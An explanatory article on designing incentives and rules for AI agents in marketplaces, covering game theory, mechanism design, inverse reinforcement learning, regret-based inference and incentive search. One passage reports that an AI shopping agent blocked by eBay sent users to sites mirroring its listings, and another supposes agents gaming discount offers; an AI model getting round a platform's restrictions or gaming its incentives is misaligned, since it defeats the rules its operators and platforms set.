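# Designing incentives and rules for AI agents from their observed behaviour

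## What does it mean to design an environment for AI agents?

An AI agent is a program that chooses its own actions within the rules that apply to it. It may search for goods, bid for work, negotiate a price or make a payment. The party that sets the rules often does not own the agent and cannot change its code, training or instructions, but it can change the agent's environment: the payments on offer, the information on display and the actions the system accepts. Environment design means influencing an agent's decisions through limited changes of this kind, and the *designer* is the party that makes them. The subject borrows from game theory, which studies choices whose results depend on what others choose, and from reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which programs learn from rewards.

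A marketplace is the clearest example of an environment designed for AI agents. In June 2026 the cryptocurrency exchange OKX launched one in which AI agents hire each other and settle the payments themselves, according to PYMNTS's *OKX Launches Marketplace for AI Agents to Do Business* (2026). Agents in such a market can belong to many owners. The operator can set fees, rank search results, show or hide a seller's record and refuse certain kinds of orders, but it cannot change the agents themselves if they shop badly.

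Agents shop badly in ways an operator can observe. In *Magentic Marketplace*, Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025) built a simulated market in which assistant agents buy for consumers from agents that represent businesses. All the models they tested favoured the first proposal to arrive, enough to give speed of reply a 10- to 30-fold advantage over quality. This pattern has at least two possible explanations: the agents may value a quick purchase, or they may simply take whatever comes first in their input. To find out, the operator could hold the offers briefly and release them together in random order. An agent that cared about speed would then have no reason to favour the top offer, so one that still takes it is probably just following the order of its input. Ranking fast sellers higher makes sense if the agents value speed, but if they take the first offer they see, the operator would do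 better to sort by price and fit.

That is one round of the subject's central cycle, in which the designer observes behaviour, infers its causes, changes a rule and observes again. Each change is both an attempt to improve the outcome and an experiment, because the response is new evidence about the agent.

### Games, utility and equilibrium

In economics, a game is any situation in which each participant's result depends on what the others do. Specifying a game requires a list of agents, a list of actions for each, and a number for each agent under every combination of actions. This number is the agent's *utility*, which is how much it values that outcome, as inferred from its choices, whether or not it has feelings.

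Suppose two agents share a search service with limited capacity. Each can limit its queries or flood the service with them. The utilities below, with agent A's listed first, come from the prisoner's dilemma in Garrido-Merchán's *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026).

| | B holds back | B floods |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| A floods | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

A *best response* is the action that gives an agent the most utility, given the rules and what the others do. If B holds back, A gets 5 from flooding and 3 from holding back. If B floods, A gets 1 from flooding and 0 from holding back. Flooding is A's best response either way, and the same is true for B. A *Nash equilibrium* is a combination of actions in which every agent is playing a best response, so no agent gains by switching alone. The only Nash equilibrium here is for both to flood, which gives each agent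 1, although each would get 3 if both held back.

If a designer charges 2.5 for flooding, an agent facing a restrained partner gets 2.5 by flooding and 3 by holding back. Against a flooding partner, it gets −1.5 by flooding and 0 by holding back. Both agents therefore hold back, and neither pays the charge. With a charge of 1.5, flooding still beats holding back against a restrained partner (3.5 to 3) but does worse against a flooding one (−0.5 to 0). The game now has two equilibria in which one agent floods and the other holds back and earns nothing. Because a small error in the charge can produce such an unequal result, a designer needs to know the size of agents' utilities as well as their order.

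A game can also have several equilibria without anyone's intervention. Suppose two agents each choose between a joint project and working alone. An agent working alone earns 3. If both join the project, each earns 4, but if only one joins, it earns 1. Both joining is an equilibrium, and so is both working alone. The agents' best responses are not enough to predict which will occur.

### A designer who moves first

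The charge worked because the designer announced it before the agents acted. Economists call this kind of game a *Stackelberg game*. One party, the leader, commits first, and the others, the followers, respond.

A platform can gain a lot by committing to a policy before an agent acts. Suppose a platform chooses between basic and thorough checks of a listing while a selling agent chooses between standard and premium goods. The platform earns 2 from basic checks on standard goods, 4 from basic checks on premium goods, and 1 less in each case if the checks are thorough. The seller earns 1 when it pairs standard goods with basic checks or premium goods with thorough ones, and 0 otherwise. If both choose at once, basic checks are better for the platform whatever the seller does. The seller foresees this and lists standard goods, so the platform earns 2. If the platform can first commit to checking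 a random 51% of listings thoroughly, the seller does better with premium goods and the platform earns 3.49. The utilities again come from Garrido-Merchán, who puts the value of commitment in this game at 1.5. The platform gains that full amount when it checks exactly half of listings thoroughly, but the seller is then indifferent and has to break the tie in the platform's favour. The gain depends on the seller's agent observing the commitment, because a secret inspection policy doesn't change anyone's best response.

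### Agents that plan and agents that learn

Many agents take a series of actions, each of which affects what they can do next. The standard model for this is the *Markov decision process*. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probabilities with which each action leads from one state to another, a *reward* for each transition, and a discount factor that makes later rewards count for less. A *policy* is a rule that assigns an action to every state.

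Garrido-Merchán illustrates this with a corridor of three cells. An agent tries to move left or right. The move succeeds with probability 0.8; otherwise the agent stays put. Entering the right-hand cell gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode, and each step of delay multiplies a reward by 0.9. The best policy from the middle cell is to go right, and its value V satisfies V = 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.9 × V, which gives about 0.976. The value from the left-hand cell is about 0.857.

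Suppose a designer wants the agent to stay in the left-hand cell and gives it a reward of d for every step on which it chooses to stay. Staying forever is worth d + 0.9d + 0.81d + ... = 10d, so d must exceed about 0.086 for the agent to stay. An agent that values the exit at 10 instead of 1 behaves identically without this reward, but d must exceed about 0.86 to keep it in the cell.

The agent in the corridor knows the odds and can plan. Other agents have to learn as they go, and for them theorists often use a less demanding standard. *Regret* is how much more an agent would have earned by playing its best single action throughout:

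regret after T rounds = (total from the best fixed action) − (total actually earned)

where both totals take the other agents' actions as they in fact were. Say a buying agent switches between two suppliers over 100 rounds and earns 62, when the better supplier alone would have brought 70. Its regret is 8, or 0.08 a round. A *no-regret learner* is an agent whose average regret per round falls to zero as play continues. One well-known method, multiplicative weights, gives each action a probability that rises exponentially with what the action would have earned so far. Its total regret grows no faster than the square root of the number of rounds, so a hundred times as many rounds cuts the bound on average regret to a tenth.

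The no-regret property lets a designer predict something about an agent's long-run behaviour without knowing which learning algorithm the agent runs. When every agent in a game is a no-regret learner, their average joint play approaches the set of coarse correlated equilibria, which are patterns of joint play in which no agent would gain by committing in advance to one fixed action. The prediction is fairly weak because this set includes many other patterns of play besides the Nash equilibria.

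### Mechanism design: asking agents what they want

In economics, mechanism design is the study of how to choose rules for self-interested participants. *Mechanism Design and Active Systems Theory* (Novikov, 2026) dates the field from Leonid Hurwicz's papers of 1960 to 1973. A *mechanism* is a rule that maps what agents report or do to outcomes and payments. Choosing a mechanism is difficult because a good outcome usually depends on each agent's *type*, the private facts that determine its behaviour, such as its preferences and abilities.

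The classic solution to a small version of the problem is the second-price auction, which William Vickrey analysed in 1961. Each bidder submits a sealed bid, and the highest bidder wins but pays only the second-highest bid. Suppose the item is worth 10 to an agent and the best rival bid is 7. A bid of 10 or 12 wins at a price of 7, leaving a surplus of 3, while a bid of 5 loses and leaves nothing. If the item is worth only 5 to the agent, an honest bid loses and costs nothing, but a bid of 8 wins at a price of 7, for a loss of 2. Whatever the rivals bid, bidding above or below the item's true value never helps and sometimes hurts. The agent's bid affects whether it wins but not the price it pays if it does, and an honest bid wins only when the item is worth at least that price.

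A mechanism with this property is *incentive compatible*: honest reporting is each agent's best response. In symbols, if F is the rule that turns reports into outcomes and u is the agent's utility, then for every true type θ, every false report θ′ and every set of reports from the others,

u(F(θ, others), θ) ≥ u(F(θ′, others), θ).

This is the strong form, which holds whatever the others report. A weaker form requires the inequality only on average over the others' types.

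Many mechanisms are not incentive compatible. In a first-price auction, the winner pays its own bid, so an honest bidder never makes a surplus, and sensible bidders bid less than their value. With two bidders whose values are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, the equilibrium is for each to bid half its value. The auction can be made incentive compatible if the auctioneer asks the bidders for their values, halves the reported values, and enters the halves as their bids. A bidder who values the item at 0.8 then does best to report 0.8, because the auctioneer will lower the bid for it.

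The *revelation principle*, which several economists established between 1973 and 1979, generalises the trick. If a mechanism can achieve an outcome when agents play an equilibrium, another mechanism can achieve the same outcome by asking the agents for their types and giving them no reason to lie. The designer does this by building the agents' equilibrium strategies into the rules. This greatly simplifies theory, because theorists can search only the mechanisms that give agents no reason to lie. But the agents have to be able to state their types, and the designer has to know the equilibrium strategies. The auctioneer who halves the reports, for example, has to know that half is right, which is true for two bidders with uniform values but not for three.

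### Environment design: watching what agents do

Zhang and Parkes (2008), in *Enabling Environment Design via Active Indirect Elicitation*, doubted that asking agents about their preferences would work when the agents act over time. An agent in a world of many connected states would find it hard to say what each state is worth to it. It would also find it hard to rank policies, since there are very many and it has considered few of them. They also thought questioning was intrusive. They proposed instead to offer the agent an incentive and learn from its response.

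A year later, Zhang, Chen and Parkes gave the general definition in *A General Approach to Environment Design with One Agent*. An agent has private parameters θ, which represent its preferences and capabilities, and an agent function f that takes θ and the environment e and returns the agent's decision. The designer knows e and f but not θ. The designer can apply a change Δ from a set of admissible changes to turn e into a new environment e′. The designer's goal function scores the resulting decision together with Δ. In their example, the environment is a website and the private parameters are a user's tastes and free time. The designer can add, remove or move parts of the interface within a fixed template, and wants the user to stay and contribute.

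They contrast this with mechanism design on two points. First, a mechanism elicits private information through reports, whereas an environment designer infers it from repeated behaviour. Each decision in a known environment rules out every θ that would have led to a different decision, and a designer can [turn this into a search for incentives that work]. Second, an auctioneer collects the bids and allocates the item, whereas a website owner leaves the user to decide what to do. A designer who has misjudged the agent therefore finds out when it does something the designer didn't want.

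Zhang and colleagues interpret their model as a Stackelberg game with the designer as leader. When the agent is indifferent between several decisions, they plan for the one that is worst for the designer. This makes their designer more cautious than the platform that assumes ties will be broken in its favour.

The two approaches are less distinct in practice. In *Diagon*, Liu, Shang and Jin (2026) ran an experimental market in which 25 agents, five from each of five language models, posted tasks, bid for each other's work and paid for it. The agents submitted sealed bids, which are reports in the auctioneer's sense. They also chose their own contractors, judged the finished work and decided how much of the price to pay, and the market recorded each agent's past payments.

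### The designer's levers

Of the things a designer can change, rewards have the most theory behind them. Suppose requests can go through a server that always takes one second or through another that takes x seconds when a fraction x of the traffic uses it. Self-interested agents all pick the second server, since it is never slower, and everybody waits one second. An even split would reduce the average wait to 0.75 seconds. A toll equivalent to x seconds of delay on the second server raises its perceived cost to 2x, so agents spread out until 2x equals 1, which is an even split. Setting the toll requires no knowledge of any particular agent, but it assumes that agents trade money against delay at a known rate.

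Giving agents information can change their behaviour even when the rewards stay the same. Suppose two agents approach a resource that only one can use. If both yield, they get 6 each. If only one yields, it gets 2 and the other gets 7. If both press on, they get nothing. Their highest combined payoff in a Nash equilibrium is 9.33. Garrido-Merchán calculates that a mediator can raise this to 10.5 by privately recommending an action to each agent, telling both to yield half the time and exactly one to yield the rest of the time. An agent told to press on knows that the other will yield, and an agent told to yield cannot gain by disobeying.

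Disclosure can also do harm. When Liu and colleagues let agents see which model family they were dealing with, trade between families fell sharply, and neither work quality nor the agents' wealth improved as one might have hoped.

The bluntest way to design an environment is to restrict which actions agents may take. The marketplace eBay cannot edit other companies' agents, but its user agreement bars "buy-for-me agents" that place orders without human review, and by November 2026 it had begun to block some agents, including Meta's Muse, from browsing at all. Apetrei (2026) reports in *eBay restricts third-party AI agents, including Meta's Muse* that Muse then sometimes sent users to outside sites that mirrored eBay's listings. When a rule prohibits one action, the agent picks the best of those that remain, which may be one the designer did not anticipate. A rule can also limit an action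 without banning it. In the *Diagon* market, a buyer had to pay at least half the agreed price but could withhold the rest, and 14% of adequate work still earned less than the full price.

Finally, a designer can decide who meets whom, by matching agents directly, ranking search results or removing participants. Bansal and colleagues found that some models got consumers close to the best possible result when the search tool gave them the three most suitable businesses. With an ordinary search tool, lengthening the list from three results to a hundred reduced consumers' total gain by 4.3% for GPT-4o, 44% for GPT-5 with minimal reasoning and 65.4% for Sonnet-4. These models date from 2024 and 2025 and have long since been overtaken, so the percentages should not be applied to newer ones. The losses are still informative, because an agent with perfect judgement would never do worse with a longer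 list. The rate of removal also matters, since both the quality of work and the agents' wealth fell when Liu and colleagues replaced the poorest agents six times as fast.

### Three simplifying assumptions

The simplest form of the theory assumes that the agent's preferences, θ, are known, so the designer only has to find the best admissible change given θ. In a real market θ is hidden, and sometimes it is hard to infer from behaviour. For example, an agent that never takes a certain job may dislike it or may be unable to do it.

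Environment design also assumes that the agent has a stable way of responding. Zhang and colleagues require the agent function to be fixed and known to the designer, and Zhang and Parkes require the agent's own rewards to persist from one round to the next. Without such stability, past behaviour is poor evidence of future behaviour. The assumption is often doubtful for agents that learn or whose owners swap in a new model.

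The theory also assumes that agents are *myopic*, meaning that they respond to present incentives and ignore how their behaviour will affect later ones. A *forward-looking* agent considers those effects. If a platform offers discounts to buying agents that walk away from a purchase, a forward-looking agent will walk away from things it intends to buy. Zhang and Parkes admit that persistence and myopia are both hard to satisfy, but expect mild violations to do little harm. Foresight is even harmless in some special cases. If the designer cares only whether the agent adopts one target behaviour, and the agent prefers any of the designer's changes to none, a sufficiently patient agent will adopt the target to keep receiving the incentives.

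## What can a designer learn about agents by watching them?

The least intrusive way to learn what an agent wants is to record what it does without changing the rules. A marketplace operator already logs every bid, purchase and refusal. Several methods estimate utility from such records, and they differ mainly in what they assume about how agents choose. There are some facts about an agent that none of these methods can recover, however long the record, and a designer may need them to set a payment.

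### Inverse reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning starts with a reward and looks for a policy that earns a lot of it. *Inverse reinforcement learning* starts with a policy, assumes that it is the best one for the agent, and looks for rewards that would make it so. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked out the complete set of such rewards. As Zhang and Parkes write the condition, a reward R makes the policy π optimal if

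(Pπ − Pa)(I − γPπ)⁻¹R ≥ 0 for every action a.

Here R lists the agent's reward for being in each state. Pπ is a table of the probabilities of moving from each state to each other state when the agent follows π, and Pa is the same table for an agent that takes action a in every state. The discount factor is γ, and I is the identity matrix. Multiplying R by (I − γPπ)⁻¹ gives the value of each state, which is the total discounted reward the agent can expect if it starts there and follows π. The condition therefore requires that the agent could never reach better states, on average, by taking another action once and then returning to π.

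Suppose a buying agent deals with one of two suppliers at a time, and each day it can stay or switch. The designer sees that it always leaves supplier 1 and never leaves supplier 2. Under this policy, being with supplier 2 is worth R₂/(1 − γ), and being with supplier 1 is worth R₁ + γR₂/(1 − γ). The difference is R₂ − R₁, so all the inequalities reduce to R₂ ≥ R₁. The designer learns only the order of the two rewards, even from a perfect record of the agent's behaviour. Rewards of 0 and 1 fit, and so do 0 and 1,000. Zero for both suppliers also fits, because every policy is then optimal.

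Ng and Russell dealt with this by choosing, among the rewards that fit, one that makes the observed policy beat the alternatives by the widest margin. The margin would grow without limit if rewards could, so the analyst has to cap their size. With a small penalty on large rewards, a cap of 1 in either direction gives the two suppliers rewards of −1 and 1, and a cap of 10 gives −10 and 10. The estimated gap between the suppliers is therefore 2 or 20, depending entirely on the analyst's choice of cap.

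This matters little if the aim is to train a robot to copy an expert, since any reward that reproduces the expert's behaviour will do. But the payment needed to influence an agent depends on the size of its rewards, as with the agent in the corridor. To keep the buying agent with supplier 1, the designer must pay at least R₂ − R₁ a day, and the designer can't work out that difference from the record.

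### Inverse game theory

When several agents interact, what each one does depends on the others, so a designer has to infer utilities from joint play. Kuleshov and Schrijvers (2016), in *Inverse Game Theory*, assume that the observed play is a *correlated equilibrium*. This is a pattern of play that a mediator could produce by privately recommending an action to each agent, with no agent having a reason to disobey. Write p(a, b) for the frequency with which an agent plays a while the others play b, and u for the agent's utility. Then for every action a and every alternative a′,

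Σ p(a, b) u(a, b) ≥ Σ p(a, b) u(a′, b),

where both sums run over everything the others might do. A game theorist usually knows u and solves for p. Here the designer knows p and solves for u, and since u enters each inequality linearly, standard linear programming can find utilities that satisfy them all.

The difficulty is the number of utilities. With 20 agents and three actions each, there are about 3.5 billion combinations of actions, and each agent's utility could differ in every one. If each agent is affected only by two neighbours, 27 numbers per agent are enough. Kuleshov and Schrijvers prove that when the designer knows this kind of structure, the computation time grows only polynomially with the size of the problem. Explaining a Nash equilibrium is therefore easier than finding one, which is intractable in general even for two players. But if the designer must also work out which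 agents affect which, the problem becomes NP-hard, so no known method solves every case in a reasonable time. A platform may well be in this position, because it knows which agents trade with each other but perhaps not which ones react to each other's prices.

Utilities that fit the observed behaviour may still be wrong. All-zero utilities satisfy the inequalities here too, and so does any solution multiplied by a positive number. Kuleshov and Schrijvers exclude these by requiring each agent's utility parameters to add up to 1, which fixes the scale by convention.

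A more serious problem is that a designer who observes only one equilibrium learns little about actions nobody takes. Suppose the designer only ever sees the two agents that share a search service both flooding it with queries. The designer can infer that each prefers flooding when the other floods, but not what either would do if the other held back. In the original game, flooding against a restrained partner earned 5 and holding back earned 3, so the designer needed a permanent charge. If flooding against a restrained partner earned only 2, both agents holding back would also be an equilibrium, and once they reached it they would stay there without any charge. Both games fit the observed behaviour, but they need different remedies.

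More varied data narrow the range of utilities that could explain the agents' behaviour. Kuleshov and Schrijvers give the example of drivers who cross a city every day while different roads are closed. Each closure creates a new game with the same underlying utilities, which adds inequalities that those utilities must satisfy.

Later work refines how to choose among the utilities that remain. Cui, Yu and colleagues (2025), in a paper also called *Inverse Game Theory*, choose the incenter, a point well inside the set, so that their answer depends less on which equilibria they happened to observe. *Suboptimality Loss for Inverse Learning from Imperfect Equilibria* (2026) doesn't require play to be exactly in equilibrium, and looks for utilities that make every observation approximately an equilibrium. Both are sensible ways to pick an answer, but neither can supply information that the behaviour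 doesn't contain.

### Strategic equivalence

An agent's behaviour can reveal only the differences in utility between its own actions, even if a designer sees how it responds to everything the others might do. Suppose agent i's utility changes from U(aᵢ, a₋ᵢ) to U(aᵢ, a₋ᵢ) + W(a₋ᵢ), where aᵢ is its own action and a₋ᵢ stands for the actions of the others. Because W does not depend on agent i's own action, the differences between its options stay the same, as do its best responses, its regret and the behaviour of typical learning algorithms. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Learning a Game by Paying the Agents*, call two games *strategically equivalent* if each agent's utilities in them differ only by such a term. Their method uses payments to learn utilities, but it too can learn only the differences between an agent's own actions.

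The missing term doesn't affect predictions of the agents' behaviour, but it can determine whether a change helps or harms them. In the search-service game, agent A gets 3 if both agents hold back and 1 if both flood, so a charge that makes both hold back leaves A better off. If A's utility were 4 lower whenever B held back, perhaps because A profits from B's queries, A would still gain 2 by flooding when B holds back and 1 by flooding when B floods. It would therefore behave exactly as before, and the designer couldn't distinguish the two cases however long they watched A. But A would now get −1 if both held back and 1 if both flooded, so the same charge would make it worse off.

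How much ambiguity a designer can accept depends on the purpose. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) catalogues the changes to a reward that leave a given kind of data unaltered, so that an analyst can check whether those changes would affect the intended use. A designer who wants to predict how many queries A will send can ignore W, but one who promises to make the agents better off needs other evidence, such as their owners' accounts.

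### Inferring values from low regret

Agents that are still learning may be far from equilibrium. *Econometrics for Learning Agents* (Nekipelov, Syrgkanis and Tardos, 2015) replaces the equilibrium assumption with the weaker one that each agent has low regret, and applies it to auctions for advertising space beside search results. Advertisers bid an amount per click, and the platform ranks them by their bids, adjusted by a score for each advertiser. For each click, an advertiser pays the lowest bid that would have kept its position. The platform knows the rules and all the bids, but not v, the value of a click to the advertiser.

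Since it knows the rules, the platform can recalculate past auctions with one advertiser's bids replaced by a single fixed bid b′, leaving everyone else's as they were. Let ΔP be the change in the advertiser's clicks per auction and ΔC the change in its costs. If the advertiser's average regret is at most ε, then for every b′

v × ΔP(b′) ≤ ΔC(b′) + ε.

Suppose an advertising agent received 100 clicks for 200 coins over 1,000 auctions. A higher fixed bid would have brought 120 clicks for 300 coins, and a lower one 60 clicks for 80 coins. If the agent has no regret, the 20 extra clicks from the higher bid were worth at most 100 coins to it, so a click is worth at most 5 coins. The 40 clicks it gained over the lower bid were worth at least the extra 120 coins it paid, so a click is worth at least 3 coins. If the designer allows for a total regret of 20 coins, the range widens to between 2.5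 and 6 coins.

The designer does not usually know how much regret to allow, so Nekipelov and colleagues compute the set of all pairs of value and regret that fit the bids. Hartline (2026), in *The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms*, describes a simple way to get a single estimate by taking the value that implies the least regret. The method needs no assumption about which learning algorithm the agent runs, but it does assume that the value of a click stays fixed during the period, which is more plausible over a week than a year.

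Nekipelov and colleagues tried this on a week of data from nine advertisers on Microsoft's search engine Bing. They picked accounts that changed their bids often, up to several times an hour, because these were probably using software. Typical bids were about 60% of the inferred value of a click. Almost 30% of an account's listings could be explained with practically no regret. Regret for the rest was spread fairly evenly up to about 40% of what the best fixed bid would have earned. Nekipelov and colleagues suggest that many of these listings were still in a learning phase. Nobody outside the advertisers' firms knew the true values, so they could not check whether their estimates were right.

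In *An Experimental Evaluation of Regret-Based Econometrics*, Nisan and Noti (2016) could check estimates of bidders' values because they had assigned the values themselves. They had 120 people bid in groups of five, with 1,500 auctions in 25 minutes and values of 21 to 45 coins per click. The bidders kept changing their bids and never settled into an equilibrium. In auctions with the payment rule that search engines commonly use, the low-regret method had an error of 25.5%, against 28.9% and 30.6% for two methods that assume equilibrium, but only the difference from 30.6% was statistically significant. In auctions where honest bidding is the best response, the low-regret method and a simple average of the bids both had an error of 23.4%. Assuming low regret instead of equilibrium therefore did not reduce accuracy, though errors of about a quarter are large for someone who has to set a price.

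The errors were also uneven. Bidders with the highest value lost less than 6% of what the best fixed bid would have earned them, but those with the lowest value lost more than half. The low-value bidders kept trying to win positions that weren't worth the price, so the method overestimated their value. In the auctions with the common payment rule, its estimate of the lowest value averaged 137% of the true value. Software may not share this weakness, but any analyst who assumes that an agent makes few mistakes will misread its mistakes as preferences.

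A designer needs estimates that predict what happens after a change. Hartline reports that Noti and Syrgkanis (2021) developed a low-regret method for online advertising auctions that predicted behaviour after changes, such as a shift in supply, better than classical methods did.

### What noisy choices reveal

An agent that always picks its favourite option reveals which option that is, but not by how much it is better. An agent that sometimes picks the other one reveals more, provided that its mistakes become rarer as the gap in utility grows. The standard model of such behaviour is the *logit* rule. With two options A and B,

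probability of A = 1 / (1 + e^(−β × gap)),

where the gap is A's utility minus B's and β is the agent's *sensitivity*, or how strongly its choices respond to utility. At a sensitivity of zero the agent chooses at random, and at a very high one it almost always picks the better option.

Suppose an agent picks A 73.1% of the time. Under the formula, β × gap must then equal 1, but the gap could be 1 with a sensitivity β of 1, or 0.5 with a β of 2. More observations under the same rules would make the 73.1% more precise but wouldn't distinguish between these explanations. Paying the agent 0.5 for choosing B would, because it halves the gap in the first case and removes it in the second.

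| | Picks A with no payment | Picks A when B pays 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Gap 1, sensitivity 1 | 73.1% | 62.2% |
| Gap 0.5, sensitivity 2 | 73.1% | 50.0% |

About a hundred choices under the new payment are enough to tell these apart fairly reliably. With a payment of only 0.1, the two predictions would be 71.1% and 69.0%, and the designer would need nearly 3,000 choices for the same confidence. The payment also lets the designer express the gap in money. Sometimes a price changes for unrelated reasons, and the designer can get this information just by watching. Otherwise it has to run an experiment.

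*Inverse Game Theory for Stackelberg Games* (Wu, Fang and colleagues, 2022) proves that this kind of noise helps a leader learn a follower's utilities. A perfectly rational follower switches abruptly from one action to another as the leader's strategy changes, and between switches its behaviour doesn't show how much it prefers one action to another. A noisy follower's choices shift gradually, so the leader can learn its utilities more efficiently.

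Some of the ambiguity returns when agents plan ahead. An agent may accept a badly paid job because it likes the work or because the job leads to a valuable client. In *Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) show that if a planner chooses by a form of the logit rule with a known amount of noise, an analyst can assign any long-run value to each state and still find a reward that explains the planner's policy. With ten states and four actions, there are 40 rewards to find, but the choice probabilities provide only 30 independent numbers, which leaves ten free. The solution is again to observe the agent under different conditions. If it still accepts the job when the job no longer leads to the client, it probably likes the work. Cao and colleagues prove that observing the agent in two environments determines the reward up to an added constant, if the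 consequences of actions or the discount factor differ enough between them.

### DIML: inferring the incentives from the learning

All these methods treat the rules of the game as known and the agents' utilities as unknown. *DIML* (An and Du, 2026) addresses the case where the rules are unknown, such as on platforms with secret ranking or rebate formulas. An outsider, such as an auditor or a second designer who wants to add its own incentives, sees what the agents do but not what they receive. The method, differentiable inverse mechanism learning, infers the rules from how agents change their behaviour over time.

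It begins with a candidate payoff rule, which can be a neural network that takes everyone's actions and returns a payoff for each agent. For each round in the record, the method holds the other agents' actions fixed and uses the candidate rule to calculate what an agent would have received from every action open to it, including those it did not take. It then simulates how the agent would have learned from these payoffs. The simulated agent keeps a score Q for each action and updates it by

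new Q = (1 − α) × old Q + α × payoff,

where α is the speed of learning. The scores determine the probabilities of its next action through the logit rule, with some random exploration added. Finally, the method checks how probable the agent's actual next action was under this simulation. Multiplying these probabilities over all agents and rounds gives the *likelihood* of the record. The method adjusts the candidate rule to raise the likelihood, and repeats.

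Say an agent has two actions, both with a score of 0, and learns at a speed of 0.5. A candidate rule gives payoffs of 2 for the first action and 0 for the second. The scores become 1 and 0, and with a sensitivity of 1 the simulated agent picks the first action with probability 73.1%. If the real agent also picks the first action, this favours the candidate over a rule with the payoffs reversed, which would have made that choice only 26.9% likely.

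The method estimates the incentive rule, not the agents' private tastes. An and Du assume that the agents learn from the payoffs the rule gives them. If an agent also privately disliked some action, the fitted rule would show too low a payoff for that action. An and Du also prove that logit choices identify only payoff differences between an agent's own actions, and identify these only up to a common scale if the sensitivity is unknown.

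The experiments tested DIML on simulated agents. In the first, four agents with five actions each (625 combinations) played under a randomly generated neural network. DIML recovered the payoff differences more accurately than a method that estimated a separate payoff for every combination. Two further experiments used three agents with seven actions each, one with congestion charges and one with contributions to a public good. In these, a model that was given the correct economic formula and only had to estimate its parameters came close to zero error, while DIML remained competitive without the formula. The largest experiments had 40 to 300 agents with 10 to 40 actions, and payoffs depended only on an agent's own action and on how many agents chose each one. DIML's errors in payoff differences were very small at every size, but its predictions of joint play got worse as the number of agents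 grew.

Those predictions were for agents with new learning settings under the old payoff rule. Designers more often want to predict how the same agents will respond to new payoffs, which An and Du did not test directly.

The method also depends heavily on its model of learning. When An and Du gave it wrong learning settings, such as a wrong sensitivity, its errors rose in every comparison, and its predictions of joint play worsened most. In the example above, if scores of 1 and 0 explain the agent's choice, a learning speed of 0.5 implies a payoff of 2, whereas a speed of 0.1 implies a payoff of 10. A designer who assumed the wrong speed could match the observed choice perfectly and still be wrong about the payoff by a factor of five.

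In these tests, the simulated agents still learned by the kind of rule DIML assumes, and only the settings were wrong. A real market may contain agents that learn by quite different rules, or language models, whose preferences may not be stable at all. DIML also needs agents to try a wide range of actions, because the record of a market that has settled into routine contains little evidence about the payoffs of other actions.

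## How can a designer find incentives that work by testing an agent's responses?

A designer who controls the payments can make an offer, see what the agent does, and choose the next offer accordingly, rather than wait for informative behaviour. Suppose a platform wants an agent to do a task that costs the agent 0.55. The agent is myopic, so it accepts any offer above 0.55. The platform knows only that the cost is between 0 and 0.8, and it can pay at most 0.8.

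The designer starts in the middle of the range, with an offer just above 0.4. The agent refuses, so the task must cost it more than 0.4. The designer then offers just above 0.6, the middle of the remaining range, and the agent accepts. The designer now has an incentive that works, although it knows only that the cost lies between about 0.4 and 0.6. If every offer exceeds the designer's guess by 0.01, six offers are always enough either to find one the agent accepts or to show that the cost is within 0.01 of the most the designer can pay.

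### Policy teaching with known rewards

Zhang and Parkes extended this kind of search to agents that plan a series of actions. In *policy teaching*, the agent acts in a Markov decision process and the designer attaches an incentive Δ(s) to each state s. The agent then plans using the reward R + Δ instead of its original reward R. The designer wants the agent to follow a target policy, π_T.

If the designer knows R, it can find the cheapest suitable payments with a linear program, a type of problem that computers solve quickly even when it is large:

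minimise V_Δ(start), subject to

(Pπ_T − Pa)(I − γPπ_T)⁻¹(R + Δ) ≥ ε for every action a other than the target action,

V_Δ(start) ≤ D_max,

Δ(s) ≥ 0 for every state s.

Here V_Δ(start) is the discounted total that the designer expects to pay an agent that begins in the start state and follows the target policy. The first constraint is the condition from inverse reinforcement learning, applied to the reward plus the payments, with ε in place of zero.

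Suppose the buying agent that always leaves supplier 1 for supplier 2 values a day with supplier 1 at 0 and a day with supplier 2 at 1, and has a discount factor of 0.9. The designer wants it to use supplier 1 every day. With ε at 0.01, the cheapest solution is to pay the agent 1.01 for each day with supplier 1 and nothing for supplier 2. An agent that begins with supplier 1 then collects payments with a discounted total of 1.01 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + ...) = 10.1.

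The spending limit, D_max, determines whether this is possible. With a limit of 10, the linear program has no solution, so the designer knows that incentives within that limit can't produce the target policy.

The last constraint bans punishments, which raises the designer's cost considerably. If the designer could charge the agent 1.01 for each day with supplier 2, the agent would stay with supplier 1 and never pay the charge, so the designer would get the same behaviour for nothing. But many designers can't impose charges. For example, an advertiser can pay a website to rearrange its links but can't fine the website for refusing.

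The margin ε rules out ties. An agent that received exactly 1 a day for using supplier 1 would be indifferent between the suppliers and might pick either. Some policies always involve a tie if the designer can pay only for states. For example, an agent that stays with whichever supplier it has must value the two equally, since otherwise it would switch to the better one. Zhang and Parkes note that the designer can avoid such ties by paying for actions in particular states, such as staying with the current supplier.

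### Active indirect elicitation

The designer usually doesn't know R, so it can't calculate how large the payments must be. Zhang and Parkes's solution, *active indirect elicitation*, works as follows:

1. The designer considers every reward function that fits the agent's present behaviour and for which some admissible payments would induce the target policy.
2. It picks one of these as a guess and calculates payments that would make the target policy strictly best if the guess were right.
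3. It offers those payments and observes the agent's new policy.
4. If the agent follows the target policy, the designer stops. Otherwise it discards every reward function under which the new policy would not have been a best response to those payments, and returns to step 2.

A failed attempt always eliminates the guess, because an agent with that reward function would have followed the target policy. It also eliminates similar reward functions. The payments were meant to make the target policy best by a margin of ε, so a small error in the guess would not have changed the prediction. Specifically, the designer can rule out every reward function that differs from the guess by less than

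δ = ε(1 − γ) / 2γ

in every state. If rewards have a known upper and lower limit, only a finite number of regions of this size fit between them, so the search must end however the designer picks its guesses. If it runs out of candidates, no admissible payments can induce the target policy with the required margin.

Observing a whole policy is also more informative than asking a question. An answer typically adds one constraint on the agent's preferences, while a new policy adds one for each action the agent didn't choose in each state.

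### Why the designer should guess the centre

In the task example, the designer guessed the middle of the range, so a refusal eliminated half of it. With many states, the candidates form a solid with one dimension for each state's reward. The equivalent of the middle is its *centroid*, or centre of mass.

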